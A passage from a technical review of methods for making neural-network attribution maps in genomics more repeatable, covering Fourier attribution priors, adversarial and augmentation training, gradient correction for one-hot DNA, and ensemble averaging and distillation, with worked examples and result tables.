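A map with a single one-letter spike contains every wave equally. If we ignore the initial smoothing and set T to 143, its penalty is about 0.52. A smooth bump about 16 letters wide contains almost no waves above T, so its penalty is close to 0. Adding more such bumps doesn't increase the penalty, and moving a bump along the sequence doesn't change it. A broad bump over irrelevant DNA also has a penalty close to 0, because the formula doesn't take into account where the motifs are.

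### How much the retrained models agreed

To compare models, Tseng and colleagues computed DeepSHAP maps for a sample of test sequences with peaks. They scored each pair of maps by continuous Jaccard similarity, which extends the Jaccard index from sets to lists of numbers. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues define this measure in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018). The overlap of two scores at one position is the smaller of their absolute values, made negative if the scores have opposite signs. Their union is the larger absolute value. The similarity is the sum of the overlaps divided by the sum of the unions.

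Their example compares the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other lists. The first, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), matches only the tall peak, with a similarity of 4/11, or 0.36. The second, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), matches everything except the peak, with a similarity of 7/11, or 0.64. Ordinary correlation reverses the order, giving 0.98 and 0.87, because it multiplies scores together, so one large value dominates.

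The technical note defines the measure on a scale from −1 to 1. Tseng and colleagues report values from about 30 to 406, so their version must use a different scale, and 134.3 is not a percentage. Their results table has no random baseline. Readers can therefore tell that agreement rose, but not how far it was from chance or from a perfect match.

In the table below, each cell gives the value without the penalty and then with it. The accuracies are the best of 30 runs.

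| Dataset | Accuracy, binary models | Similarity, binary models | Similarity, profile models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.00% → 88.35% | 95.6 → 134.3 | 332.9 → 405.6 |
| GATA2 | 85.52% → 86.22% | 105.8 → 140.5 | 369.1 → 390.5 |
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 | 84.64% → 85.44% | 107.0 → 129.0 | 216.7 → 246.5 |
| K562 accessibility | 90.05% → 90.36% | 121.1 → 197.5 | 210.2 → 236.0 |

The penalty raised similarity in all eight comparisons. Similarity rose by 63% for K562 binary models, while the best accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points. For profile models, similarity rose less, by between 6% (GATA2) and 22% (SPI1).

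Profile models also had higher similarity than binary models on every dataset, even when only the binary models had the penalty. For SPI1, similarity was 332.9 for unpenalised profile models and 134.3 for penalised binary ones. The inputs differ in length, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that what a network learns to predict can affect the repeatability of its maps as much as the penalty does.

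Tseng and colleagues also compared models trained on all the data with models trained on 1% of it. The penalty raised the similarity between them from 31.4 to 121.3 for K562 profile models and from 77.6 to 233.1 for SPI1 profile models. With so few examples, many functions fit the data, and an assumption about motif length rules out some of them.

### The choice of baseline

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that the unpenalised models had no other regularisation, which makes them an easy baseline to beat. Another reviewer noted that the researchers kept models after only one or two passes through the training data, and suspected that this rapid overfitting contributed to the unstable maps.

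The researchers tested L2 regularisation, the standard penalty on large weights, on binary SPI1 models. It improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but made the importance maps worse. They ranked the letters of each test sequence by importance and checked how well the ranking picked out the roughly 200 letters under the measured peak, using the area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC). This score is 1 if every letter under the peak outranks every letter outside it. The auPRC was 0.595 with no regularisation, 0.585 with L2 and 0.616 with the Fourier penalty.

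In the linear example with two tied inputs, a penalty on large weights made every seed reach the same answer. It is unclear whether the penalty has a similar effect on these networks, because the comparison measured the quality of the maps, not their agreement between starts. Tseng and colleagues found it hard to train with both penalties at once, so they did not test the combination, which many analysts would want.

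The researchers also tried two earlier attribution priors. The first penalises differences between neighbouring scores, and the second favours maps that concentrate importance on few letters. At first both matched the Fourier penalty on peak overlap, with auPRCs of 0.616 and 0.619, but the models trained with them predicted significantly worse. After the researchers adjusted the strength of these priors to improve prediction, the overlap fell to 0.601 and 0.597. A likely reason is that both priors discourage motifs as well as noise. The first penalises the change in scores at a motif's edges, and the second penalises a sequence with five motifs more than a sequence with one, because it has more important letters.

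### Two Nanog motifs

Unstable maps can change a biologist's conclusions. Tseng and colleagues used TF-MoDISco to look for recurring motifs in the maps of their Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 profile models. The program cuts out high-scoring stretches, groups similar ones and averages each group into a motif. For the Nanog prediction, it found two known Nanog motifs, ATCAA and GGAAAT, and a motif shared by Oct4 and Sox2 in the maps of the model trained with the penalty. It found neither Nanog motif in the maps of the model trained without the penalty.

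The researchers then used the motifs to mark likely binding sites in the test sequences and compared these with ChIP-nexus data. ChIP-nexus is a separate experiment that locates bound proteins to within about 10 letters, much more precisely than ChIP-seq. They ranked the sites by attribution, from highest to lowest, and working down the list recovered substantially more of the experimentally supported Nanog sites with the penalised model.

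This single example cannot show that every unpenalised start would miss the same two motifs. Some of the difference could also come from randomness in the motif-finding program. Shrikumar and colleagues found its clustering step somewhat unstable and added 200 repeated runs by default to stabilise it. The ChIP-nexus check still shows that the additional motifs correspond to real binding.

### Whether the penalty only tidies the maps

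A network trained to produce tidy maps might learn to do so without changing what its predictions depend on. Its gradients would then satisfy the penalty even though background letters still influenced the output.

Experiments on images give some reason for concern. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually indicated the right answer. They trained some networks with a penalty for attributions that fell outside the clothing or did not match its outline. These penalties increased the attributions' agreement with the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcuts were assigned at random. Changing the training images instead, for instance by showing the clothing alone, improved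 that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

Tseng and colleagues partly answer this by penalising gradients but evaluating the models with DeepSHAP. Small ripples should affect DeepSHAP less, so a network that had only removed ripples from its gradients would show little improvement. However, improvement on a second attribution method is not conclusive. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) found that a different attribution penalty for image classifiers also improved maps from methods not used in training, but still warns that such agreement does not establish what causes a model's predictions.

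The location of the attributions is stronger evidence. In the image experiments, the penalty specified where the attributions should fall, so better agreement with the outline partly measured how well training had worked. The Fourier penalty specifies only how wide the bumps should be. If it merely reshaped the maps, there would be no particular reason for importance to move towards real binding sites. The next table gives the results for binding sites that the researchers did not use in training. The sites for the three stem-cell proteins come from ChIP-nexus, and those for K562 come from DNase-seq footprints, which are short stretches of DNA that a bound protein shields from the DNase enzyme.

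| Model | Share of importance in binding sites | auPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2, profile | 0.689 → 0.787 | 0.598 → 0.630 |
| K562, profile | 0.236 → 0.298 | 0.215 → 0.256 |
| Nanog/Oct4/Sox2, binary | 0.806 → 0.830 | 0.644 → 0.647 |
| K562, binary | 0.272 → 0.281 | 0.235 → 0.229 |

Both measures improved clearly for the profile models. The K562 result is a weaker check than the ChIP-nexus one because the footprints come from the same type of experiment as the training data. For binary models the changes were much smaller, and the auPRC for K562 fell slightly. The auPRC also fell for the binary Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 models, from 0.674 to 0.669, when the researchers measured overlap with ordinary ChIP-seq peaks.

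Tseng and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the binary task. Motifs of other proteins near a peak, but not under it, can help predict that the peak exists. A binary model is right to use them, and a penalty that makes all motifs clearer will then move some importance outside the peak. The researchers supported this explanation by finding motifs of known secondary proteins in the highlighted regions outside the binding sites. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers were unconvinced by the original account of the exceptions, and one asked for the effect to be quantified. The explanation is plausible, but if importance outside the binding sites can also count as success, the overlap scores of binary models are weak evidence of whether the penalty worked.

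Simulated DNA avoids this difficulty because the researchers know where they put the motifs. In binary models trained on synthetic sequences with SPI1 motifs, the penalty raised the average share of importance inside the motifs from 0.218 to 0.659, and the auPRC from 0.422 to 0.607. Both gains are much larger than those on the real binding sites, though the task is much simpler.

A second simulation tested whether models would use overall G and C content as a shortcut for identifying positive sequences. The researchers made the background of these sequences up to 4 percentage points richer in G and C than that of the negative ones. As the difference grew, unpenalised models gave increasingly different importance to G/C and A/T letters in the background, while penalised models largely did not. The penalised models still gave importance to motifs rich in G and C.

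However, the researchers measured reliance on the shortcut from the attributions, so this result is open to the same objection as the maps. A more direct test would change the background composition but not the motifs, and measure how much each model's prediction changed. Dembinsky and colleagues ran a similar test on their networks, using images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. The penalised binary models' better accuracy suggests that their predictions changed too, but does not show which letters they stopped using.

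The penalty can also introduce the same error into every model. One reviewer pointed out that RNA-binding proteins may recognise patterns that are shorter and looser than the 7-letter motifs assumed here. A penalty set for longer motifs could suppress those patterns in all 30 retrained models, and an analyst could not tell from the models' close agreement that anything was missing.

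## Robustness training, sequence augmentation and gradient correction

The Fourier penalty acts on the attribution map. Other training methods penalise the network when a small change to the input changes its predictions too much. Researchers mostly use these methods to improve accuracy or protect against deliberate attacks, but a network whose output changes gradually should also have steadier gradients. Another approach does not change training, but removes a known source of noise from the gradient afterwards.

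### Limiting steep slopes during training

Ordinary training checks the network's output only at the training examples, which leaves the slopes around them largely free, as in the rippled function. Adversarial training also checks nearby inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give its objective as

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε in size

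Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct answer, L for the prediction error and E for the average over the training examples. For each example, training first searches for the change δ to the input that raises the error most, usually by following the gradient in small steps. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at that altered input. If the output changes steeply near an example, the search finds a large error there, and training flattens the slope.

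In a linear model that already predicts correctly, the worst-case input change shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training acts as a penalty on that sum. Such penalties tend to set small weights to zero. In the example with two tied inputs, the weights (1.5, −0.5) have an absolute sum of 2, so their penalty is larger than that of (1, 0). But (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have a sum of 1, so which of them training reaches still depends on the seed.

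Training with input noise adds random numbers to each input and keeps the same correct answer. In a linear model with squared error, noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) cites this as a known equivalence between training on noisy points and Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises squared weights. If σ is 0.3, noise adds 0.09 to the loss for the weights (1, 0) but only 0.045 for (0.5, 0.5), so it moves the model towards equal weights whatever the seed. Both methods make a network smoother, but in this example only noise makes retrained models agree.

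Mixup trains on blends of two examples. *Augment on Manifold* (2023) gives the formulas:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The blending weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a blend is 70% positive sequence (y = 1) and 30% negative sequence (y = 0), its target is 0.7. A sudden jump in output between two examples therefore raises the loss, so the network learns to change its output at a steady rate along the line between them. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) shows that, in some kinds of model, training on blends limits the complexity of the functions that can be learned.

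Manifold mixup blends the activity in an intermediate layer instead of the inputs, which limits how sharply the later layers can respond. In one comparison in *Manifold Mixup* (2018), test error was 6.09% with ordinary training, 5.54% with mixup and 5.16% with manifold mixup. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured the curvature of the surface that images form inside a network and found that mixup reduced it by about a factor of ten in most layers, while manifold mixup hardly changed it. The more accurate method may therefore flatten less. Mixing also does not guarantee better explanations, since *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) found a looser connection between image models and their saliency maps after training on mixed inputs.

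Spectral-norm regularisation limits slopes directly by penalising layers with large spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. In a ReLU network, no slope can exceed the product of the layers' norms, so three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 allow a slope of at most 9. The penalty lowers this limit, although the actual slopes are often far below it.

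Limiting a model's slope can also remove ripples that training on noisy, blended or adversarial inputs leaves behind. A ripple 0.01 high barely changes the output, so it adds almost nothing to the loss on those inputs. That training works better against tall spikes, such as one that fits a wrong label, because a slightly altered input misses the spike and produces a large error. With a slope limit of 1, for example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 must have a slope of 1 throughout, so every retrained model that met those conditions would have the same gradient.

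Bhusal and colleagues derive a related limit on how quickly the gradient itself can change. For a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), the gradients g at two nearby inputs satisfy

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ measures the curvature of the activation. Halving the weights cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, and Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute noisy gradients in ReLU networks to such sharp transitions. The formula also compares two inputs to one network. Two retrained networks can both satisfy it and still have different weights w, and therefore different maps.

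### Ordinary regularisation on synthetic DNA

Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, compared regularisation methods on synthetic regulatory DNA, where they could check saliency maps against a known answer. Models that generalised better did not necessarily produce better saliency maps, but they found no clear trade-off between the two. With appropriate tuning, conventional regularisation gave high accuracy and interpretability, similar to more sophisticated methods such as manifold mixup.

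This suggests that analysts should tune ordinary regularisation before trying anything more elaborate. On real data, however, researchers usually tune for accuracy, a criterion that Labelson and colleagues found insufficient. The choice of criterion may also explain why Tseng and colleagues found, on real SPI1 data, that an ordinary weight penalty improved predictions but made the maps slightly worse. Labelson and colleagues called for a second criterion for selecting models, and the same laboratory proposed its consistency scores a year later.

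A network's architecture can also affect how noisy its gradients are. Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, trained hybrid networks, which combine convolutional layers with attention or recurrent layers, on a similar planted-motif task. They varied the size of the pooling windows, which keep only the strongest match among neighbouring positions. Switching the first layer from ReLU to the exponential activation improved both accuracy and saliency maps when the windows were small, but only slightly when they spanned 24 positions.

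They attribute this to the wide window, which discards the exact positions of partial matches. Later layers then cannot assemble a motif from fragments, so the first layer has to learn whole motifs. Ghotra and colleagues suggest that networks that build motifs from fragments may learn a noisier function, which can still predict accurately but has noisy gradients.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

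Bhusal and colleagues trained image classifiers in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added block that blurs the activity in an early layer. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette (larger photographs in ten classes).

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same importance and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it. They also measured relative output stability (ROS). They altered the image slightly without changing the predicted class, then divided the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw outputs. ROS is the largest ratio they found, so a lower score means a more stable map. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps.

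| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, normal | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
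| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise in the images, but ROS worsened on all three datasets. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the outputs hardly change. Blurring recovered more than half of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

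Part of this trade-off may come from how ROS is defined. Adversarial training makes the raw outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator in the formula. It also leaves more pixels with scores near zero, where a tiny absolute change is a large relative one. Either effect could raise ROS even if the maps change no more than before.

The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps from 1 to 5. On whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the average rating was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. The ratings for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. However, the students could not tell by looking at a map whether it accurately represented its network.

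The link between steep slopes and unstable gradients also applies to DNA networks, and misleading inputs exist for them too. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) describes an attack that uses only valid DNA. In sequences containing the SPI1 motif, the researchers inserted into the background short strings that strongly deactivated a standard network's pattern detectors. The network's accuracy fell to 48%.

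The small changes used in adversarial training are harder to transfer from images to DNA. A picture of a shirt is still recognisable after every pixel shifts slightly, but a DNA sequence cannot contain 0.9 of an A and 0.1 of a G. The smallest real change replaces a whole letter, which can destroy a binding site. If training searched for the worst such replacement and kept the original label, it would often teach the network to ignore the loss of a motif. In the experiment with 327 accurate networks, adversarial training made the maps of one ReLU design noisier.

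The image results differ from the genomic cases in two other ways. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points, so the classifiers were far from equally accurate. Bhusal and colleagues tested how maps respond to altered inputs, which does not show whether networks trained from different seeds would agree.

### Training on altered DNA

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023) built *EvoAug*, software that alters training sequences in ways that resemble evolution. It can change single letters, insert or delete stretches, swap two segments, add random noise to the one-hot encoding, or replace a sequence with its reverse complement, which is the same DNA read from the opposite strand. The altered sequence keeps the original's label, even though some alterations destroy a motif. The researchers expect motifs to survive on average, and they then fine-tune the network on the original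 sequences to correct any bias.

Each alteration builds in an assumption about biology. Insertions and deletions train the network to ignore the distance between motifs, and swapping segments trains it to ignore their order. As with the Fourier penalty, a wrong assumption could bias every retrained network, so fine-tuning matters for interpretation as well as accuracy.

Lee and colleagues first tested EvoAug on Basset, using about 437,000 training sequences of 600 letters, each labelled as accessible or not in 161 cell types and tissues. They trained five networks with each combination of alterations. EvoAug improved accuracy, and combining several alterations improved it most. Fine-tuning improved it further. Random mutations and combinations of alterations also made the first layer's pattern detectors match known motifs better.

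The researchers then compared the networks' predictions with laboratory measurements of single-letter changes in 15 regulatory sequences. Before fine-tuning, networks trained with random mutations or input noise predicted these effects poorly. Lee and colleagues explain that such training flattens the function around each sequence, which shrinks the predicted effects of single-letter changes. In the Basset experiments, the mutation step changed 15% of the letters. A 10-letter motif had about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of remaining intact, so most altered copies kept their label despite losing part of any given motif. After fine-tuning, these networks predicted the effects better than normally trained ones. Smoothness training therefore removes some steepness that reflects real biology, and the network needs the original data to recover it.

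EvoAug also improved most results for DeepSTARR, a network that predicts how strongly 249-letter fly sequences activate two types of gene promoter. The exceptions were the results with reverse complements and random mutations. On nine protein-binding datasets, EvoAug consistently improved accuracy but fine-tuning added no significant gain, which suggests that EvoAug's assumptions suited those simpler tasks.

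Yu, Muthukumar and Koo ported EvoAug to another programming framework in *EvoAug-TF* and retrained DeepSTARR with it. With the full dataset, the correlations between predicted and measured activity were between about 0.63 and 0.71 for one promoter type and 0.74 and 0.79 for the other, with or without EvoAug, so EvoAug improved them by at most a few hundredths. EvoAug helped more with less data. DeepSTARR did better with EvoAug on a quarter of the training sequences than with standard training on all of them.

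Yu and colleagues also examined the attribution maps of five networks for each training method. On the 500 most active sequences for each promoter type, EvoAug networks had higher k-attr-mean scores, so their maps repeated similar patterns more often. The researchers also shifted each sequence 20 times, by up to 30 letters in either direction, and realigned the maps. The maps from EvoAug networks varied less, whether the researchers used saliency maps, integrated gradients or DeepSHAP.

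The shift test favours EvoAug because its training includes shifts of up to 20 letters, made in the same way as those in the test. The reported p-values are all below 0.001, but the statistical test used cannot give a value below about 0.004 when it compares five networks with five others, so it is unclear what counted as a separate observation. Neither measurement shows whether retrained networks give more similar maps for the same sequence.

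### Subtracting the average gradient

Some of the noise in a DNA gradient map does not depend on how the network treats real sequences. At each position, the four one-hot numbers sum to 1, so all the data lie on the flat surface

x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1

The gradient at that position, g = (g_A, g_C, g_G, g_T), has a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the surface describes how the model's output changes when one letter replaces another. The perpendicular part describes how the output would change if all four numbers rose together. No DNA sequence can do this, so the data never constrain the perpendicular part.

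The perpendicular direction is n = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has a length of 1. The part of the gradient in that direction is (g·n)n. Since g·n is half the sum of the four gradients, each entry of (g·n)n is a quarter of the sum, which is their average. Subtracting it gives the correction that Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo proposed in 2023:

corrected g_b = g_b − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T)/4

where b is any of the four letters.

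Random starting weights can leave an arbitrary value in the perpendicular part. In a linear model trained by ordinary gradient descent, each example changes the weight of the letter it contains at a position by the same amount as the model's constant term. The sum of the four weights therefore moves in step with the constant, and the difference between the two stays at its random starting value. Suppose two retrained models have these gradients at one position:

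| Letter | Model 1, raw | Model 2, raw | Both models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| G | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| T | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The averages are 0.4 and −0.3, and subtracting them gives identical maps. If the sequence has a C here, the raw maps give it opposite signs, 0.3 and −0.4. This disagreement comes entirely from the attribution calculation, because both models predict the same effect for any replacement. For example, changing A to G lowers the output by about 0.8 in each.

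Some training methods can reduce this offset without a later correction. In a linear model, adding noise to the input penalises the sum of the four squared weights at each position. This penalty is smallest when the weights average zero, so noise has the same effect during training as the correction has afterwards. Mixup does not help, because a blend of two one-hot sequences still sums to 1 at every position. Images have a similar problem that is harder to solve. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, argue that attributions should follow the surface on which natural images lie, but they have to estimate that surface with another neural network.

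*Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) derives the same formula from mutagenesis. The gradient predicts that replacing letter b₀ with b₁ changes the output by g_b₁ − g_b₀, so adding the same amount to all four gradients doesn't affect the prediction. In the example, replacing A with C, G or T gives −0.6, −0.8 and −0.6, and keeping A gives 0. The average of these four values is −0.5, and reversing the sign gives A an importance of 0.5, as in the table.

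Sasse and colleagues tested the correction on a network that predicts chromatin accessibility in 81 cell types from 251 letters of DNA. Across 9,158 test sequences, the corrected gradients had an average correlation of 0.7 with mutagenesis, and 87% of the maps had a correlation of at least 0.6. The uncorrected gradients consistently matched mutagenesis less well. For sequences of 1,000 letters, computing the corrected gradients was about 160 times faster than mutagenesis.

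Closer agreement between the two methods does not necessarily mean a better network. When Sasse and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights, the correlation between them rose to 0.82 but the predictions got worse. They suggest that shrinking the weights removed rare nonlinear effects, which a gradient cannot describe. When they used ReLU throughout the network, the correlation fell to 0.61 with no loss of accuracy.

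They also trained the original design from four random starts. Corrected gradient maps from different starts had an average correlation of 0.52, and mutagenesis maps 0.58. The perpendicular part of the gradient cannot affect mutagenesis, so the remaining disagreement must come from how differently the retrained networks respond to real changes in DNA, and no correction to the gradient can remove it.

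## Averaging ten genomic networks and distilling them into one

Training several networks and averaging their attribution maps can reduce the disagreement that remains after gradient correction. Averaging shrinks errors that differ between networks, but not errors that all the networks share.

### How much error an average removes

Suppose each score in an attribution map is the true score plus an error, and the error has two parts. The shared part is the same in every retrained network and comes from the common training data, architecture and attribution method. The individual part changes with the seed. Let v be the variance of the error across letters and r the correlation between the errors of two networks. The shared part then has variance rv and the individual part (1 − r)v. Averaging n networks keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

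variance of the error in the average = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

If v is 1 and r is 0.3, averaging ten networks reduces the variance from 1 to 0.37. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.307, and no number of networks can bring it below 0.3.

The rippled function, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), is a favourable case for averaging. Suppose each retrained network has the same ripple shifted by a random amount. The true slope is 1, and each network's slope error is 10 times a cosine, which has a standard deviation of 7.1. The errors are uncorrelated, so averaging ten networks reduces the standard deviation to 7.1/√10, or about 2.2. That is still more than twice the true slope, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 5,000 networks.

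If the ripples lined up, r would be 1 and averaging would change nothing. Something like this could happen when networks memorise noise. Retrained networks are trained on the same noisy labels, so any spikes that fit those labels will be in the same places.

An average may also not describe any of the networks in it. With two tied inputs, half the networks might rely only on x₁ and the other half only on x₂. The averaged map would give each input half the credit, although no network uses both.

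An analyst cannot measure r without knowing the true scores. Subtracting one network's map from another's cancels both the true scores and the shared error, leaving a difference with variance 2(1 − r)v. Networks that agree more can therefore produce a worse average. Suppose v is 1. If r is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.2 and the maps look alike, but the average of ten has an error variance of 0.91. If r is 0, the difference has a variance of 2 and the maps look very different, but the average of ten has an error variance of 0.1.

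### Agreement between ensembles

Ley and colleagues tested how quickly averaging makes explanations repeatable. They drew separate groups from their 1,000 networks, averaged each group and compared the resulting explanations. Under their strictest test, two ensembles agreed only if they gave the same person the same five most important features, each with the same sign. On a dataset of loan defaults, the typical chance of agreement rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for large ensembles. On a dataset of home-equity loans, it rose from 0% to about 40% for ensembles of 12.

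They also found ways to train fewer networks. One was to add small random changes to a trained network's weights and average the results. Another was to find a path between the weights of two trained networks along which the training error stays almost constant, and average over points on the path. Combining the two reached about 40% on the home-equity data with only two trained networks. However, when the random changes were too large, the explanations could keep becoming more alike while test accuracy fell.

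High agreement between ensembles is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the maps of any two networks have a correlation of ρ, the averages of two separate groups of n networks have a correlation of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Sasse and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.52 between corrected gradient maps from different random starts. If every pair of maps had that correlation, the averages of two separate sets of ten would have a correlation of about 0.92. This would be true whether the maps shared real motifs or the same mistake.

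The patterns that the maps share can depend on the architecture. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, trained groups of 100 image classifiers and averaged the directions of each group's input gradients. They compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For their smaller images, which have 3,072 input numbers, unrelated directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Separate averages from plain convolutional networks had similarities close to 1, even when the networks differed in size. So did separate averages from residual networks, which add connections that skip layers. Averages from the two architectures were less similar to each other. Adding more networks of one architecture therefore makes an average more repeatable, but it cannot show what another architecture would have highlighted.

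### Ten teachers and one student

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing to run as one. DEGU (Distilling Ensembles for Genomic Uncertainty-aware models) is designed to get the same benefits from a single network. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*.

The method starts with ten "teacher" networks that have the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. For each training sequence, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the teachers' ten predictions. A "student" network then learns to predict these two numbers instead of the laboratory measurement. In the study, the student had the same architecture as its teachers apart from a larger output layer. Its loss is

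loss = average over sequences of [(μ̂ − μ)² + (σ̂ − σ)²]

where μ and σ are the teachers' mean and standard deviation, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the student's predictions of them. If five teachers predict an activity of 2 and five predict 3, the student's targets are 2.5 and 0.5. When the laboratory has repeated each measurement at least three times, the student can also learn to predict how much the repeats vary.

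The slope of an average function is the average of the slopes, so a student that copied the teachers' mean perfectly would also have their average gradient map. But training only compares outputs at particular sequences, and a student could match those outputs closely and still have different gradients. The researchers therefore had to test the student's maps as well as its predictions.

They tested the predictions on three kinds of data:

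- **Fly sequences.** DeepSTARR students trained on a quarter of the sequences performed about as well as ordinary DeepSTARR networks trained on all of them.
- **Human regulatory sequences.** The data came from lentiMPRA, an experiment that uses a virus to insert 230-letter sequences into cells and measures how active each one is. Students outperformed ordinary networks, by more in K562 cells than in HepG2 cells.
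- **Chromatin accessibility.** The networks predicted ATAC-seq profiles at every position in one human cell line. Students did about as well as ordinary networks and slightly worse than the full ensemble.

For the fly data, the ensemble's accuracy stopped improving at about ten teachers, and the students' at about five. Adding more teachers widened the gap between the ensemble and its students.

Because teachers can label any sequence, the researchers also trained students on sequences they had mutated, shuffled or altered with EvoAug. The teachers relabeled each altered sequence, so one that had lost a motif did not keep its original label. This relies on the teachers making accurate predictions for unfamiliar DNA.

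The researchers then compared predictions with laboratory measurements of single-letter changes in four human regulatory sequences. Students generally predicted the effects of these changes better than ordinary networks did, and training the students on altered sequences improved their predictions further. This is the study's most direct evidence about explanations, because such measurements are the experimental equivalent of an in-silico mutagenesis map, but it covers only four sequences.

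### The students' attribution maps

For the main comparison of maps, the researchers chose the 1,000 test sequences with the highest measured activity. They used DeepSHAP for the fly networks and saliency maps for the lentiMPRA networks, and applied the gradient correction to both. They measured the root-mean-square difference between each network's map and the average of the ten teachers' maps.

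The students' maps were closer to the ensemble map than those of ordinary networks in every prediction task, even though the comparison slightly favoured the ordinary networks, which were the same ten networks that made up the average. If the part of a map specific to one network has variance w, the expected squared difference from the average is 0.9w for a member of a ten-network ensemble and 1.1w for a new network trained in the same way.

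This result shows that distillation transfers the ensemble's explanations as well as its predictions, but not that those explanations are correct. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues say they assume the ensemble map best reflects the biology, and they did not check the maps against planted motifs or known binding sites. They show one sequence in which motifs for the GATA and AP-1 proteins are easier to see in a student's map. The variance formula gives their assumption some support, since an average has less individual error than a typical single map. But averaging does not remove the error that the maps share, and a student that copies the ensemble well will copy that error too.

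The researchers also compared ten students with one another. For each sequence, they calculated the variance of every attribution score across the ten networks, added up the variances and took the square root. The students agreed with one another significantly more than ordinary networks did. Part of the difference could have come from the size of the scores, because halving every score also halves this measure. So they divided each map by its largest score and repeated the comparison, and the students were still more consistent.

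However, all ten students learned from the same ten teachers. Repeating the whole procedure would involve training new teachers, whose average predictions would be slightly different, so the new student's map would probably differ by more than these results suggest. Measuring the full variation across ten students would require a separate set of ten teachers for each, or 110 networks in total.

The spread between models can also understate their error. The researchers used the predicted spread to draw a 95% interval around each prediction, μ̂ ± 1.96σ̂. For the K562 data, intervals based only on disagreement between models contained the measured value far less than 95% of the time. Measurement noise caused some of the shortfall, and intervals that allowed for it did better.

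To correct the rest, the researchers multiplied the intervals by a constant chosen so that 95% of the measurements in a validation set fell inside them. Attribution maps are harder to correct this way because there is usually no measured importance for each letter to compare them with.

### Five copies of Basenji2

Networks that make similar predictions for familiar DNA may make different predictions for the genetic differences between people. Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, trained five copies of Basenji2, which predicts 5,313 tracks from 131,072 letters of DNA. The copies differed only in their random seeds and were about equally accurate.

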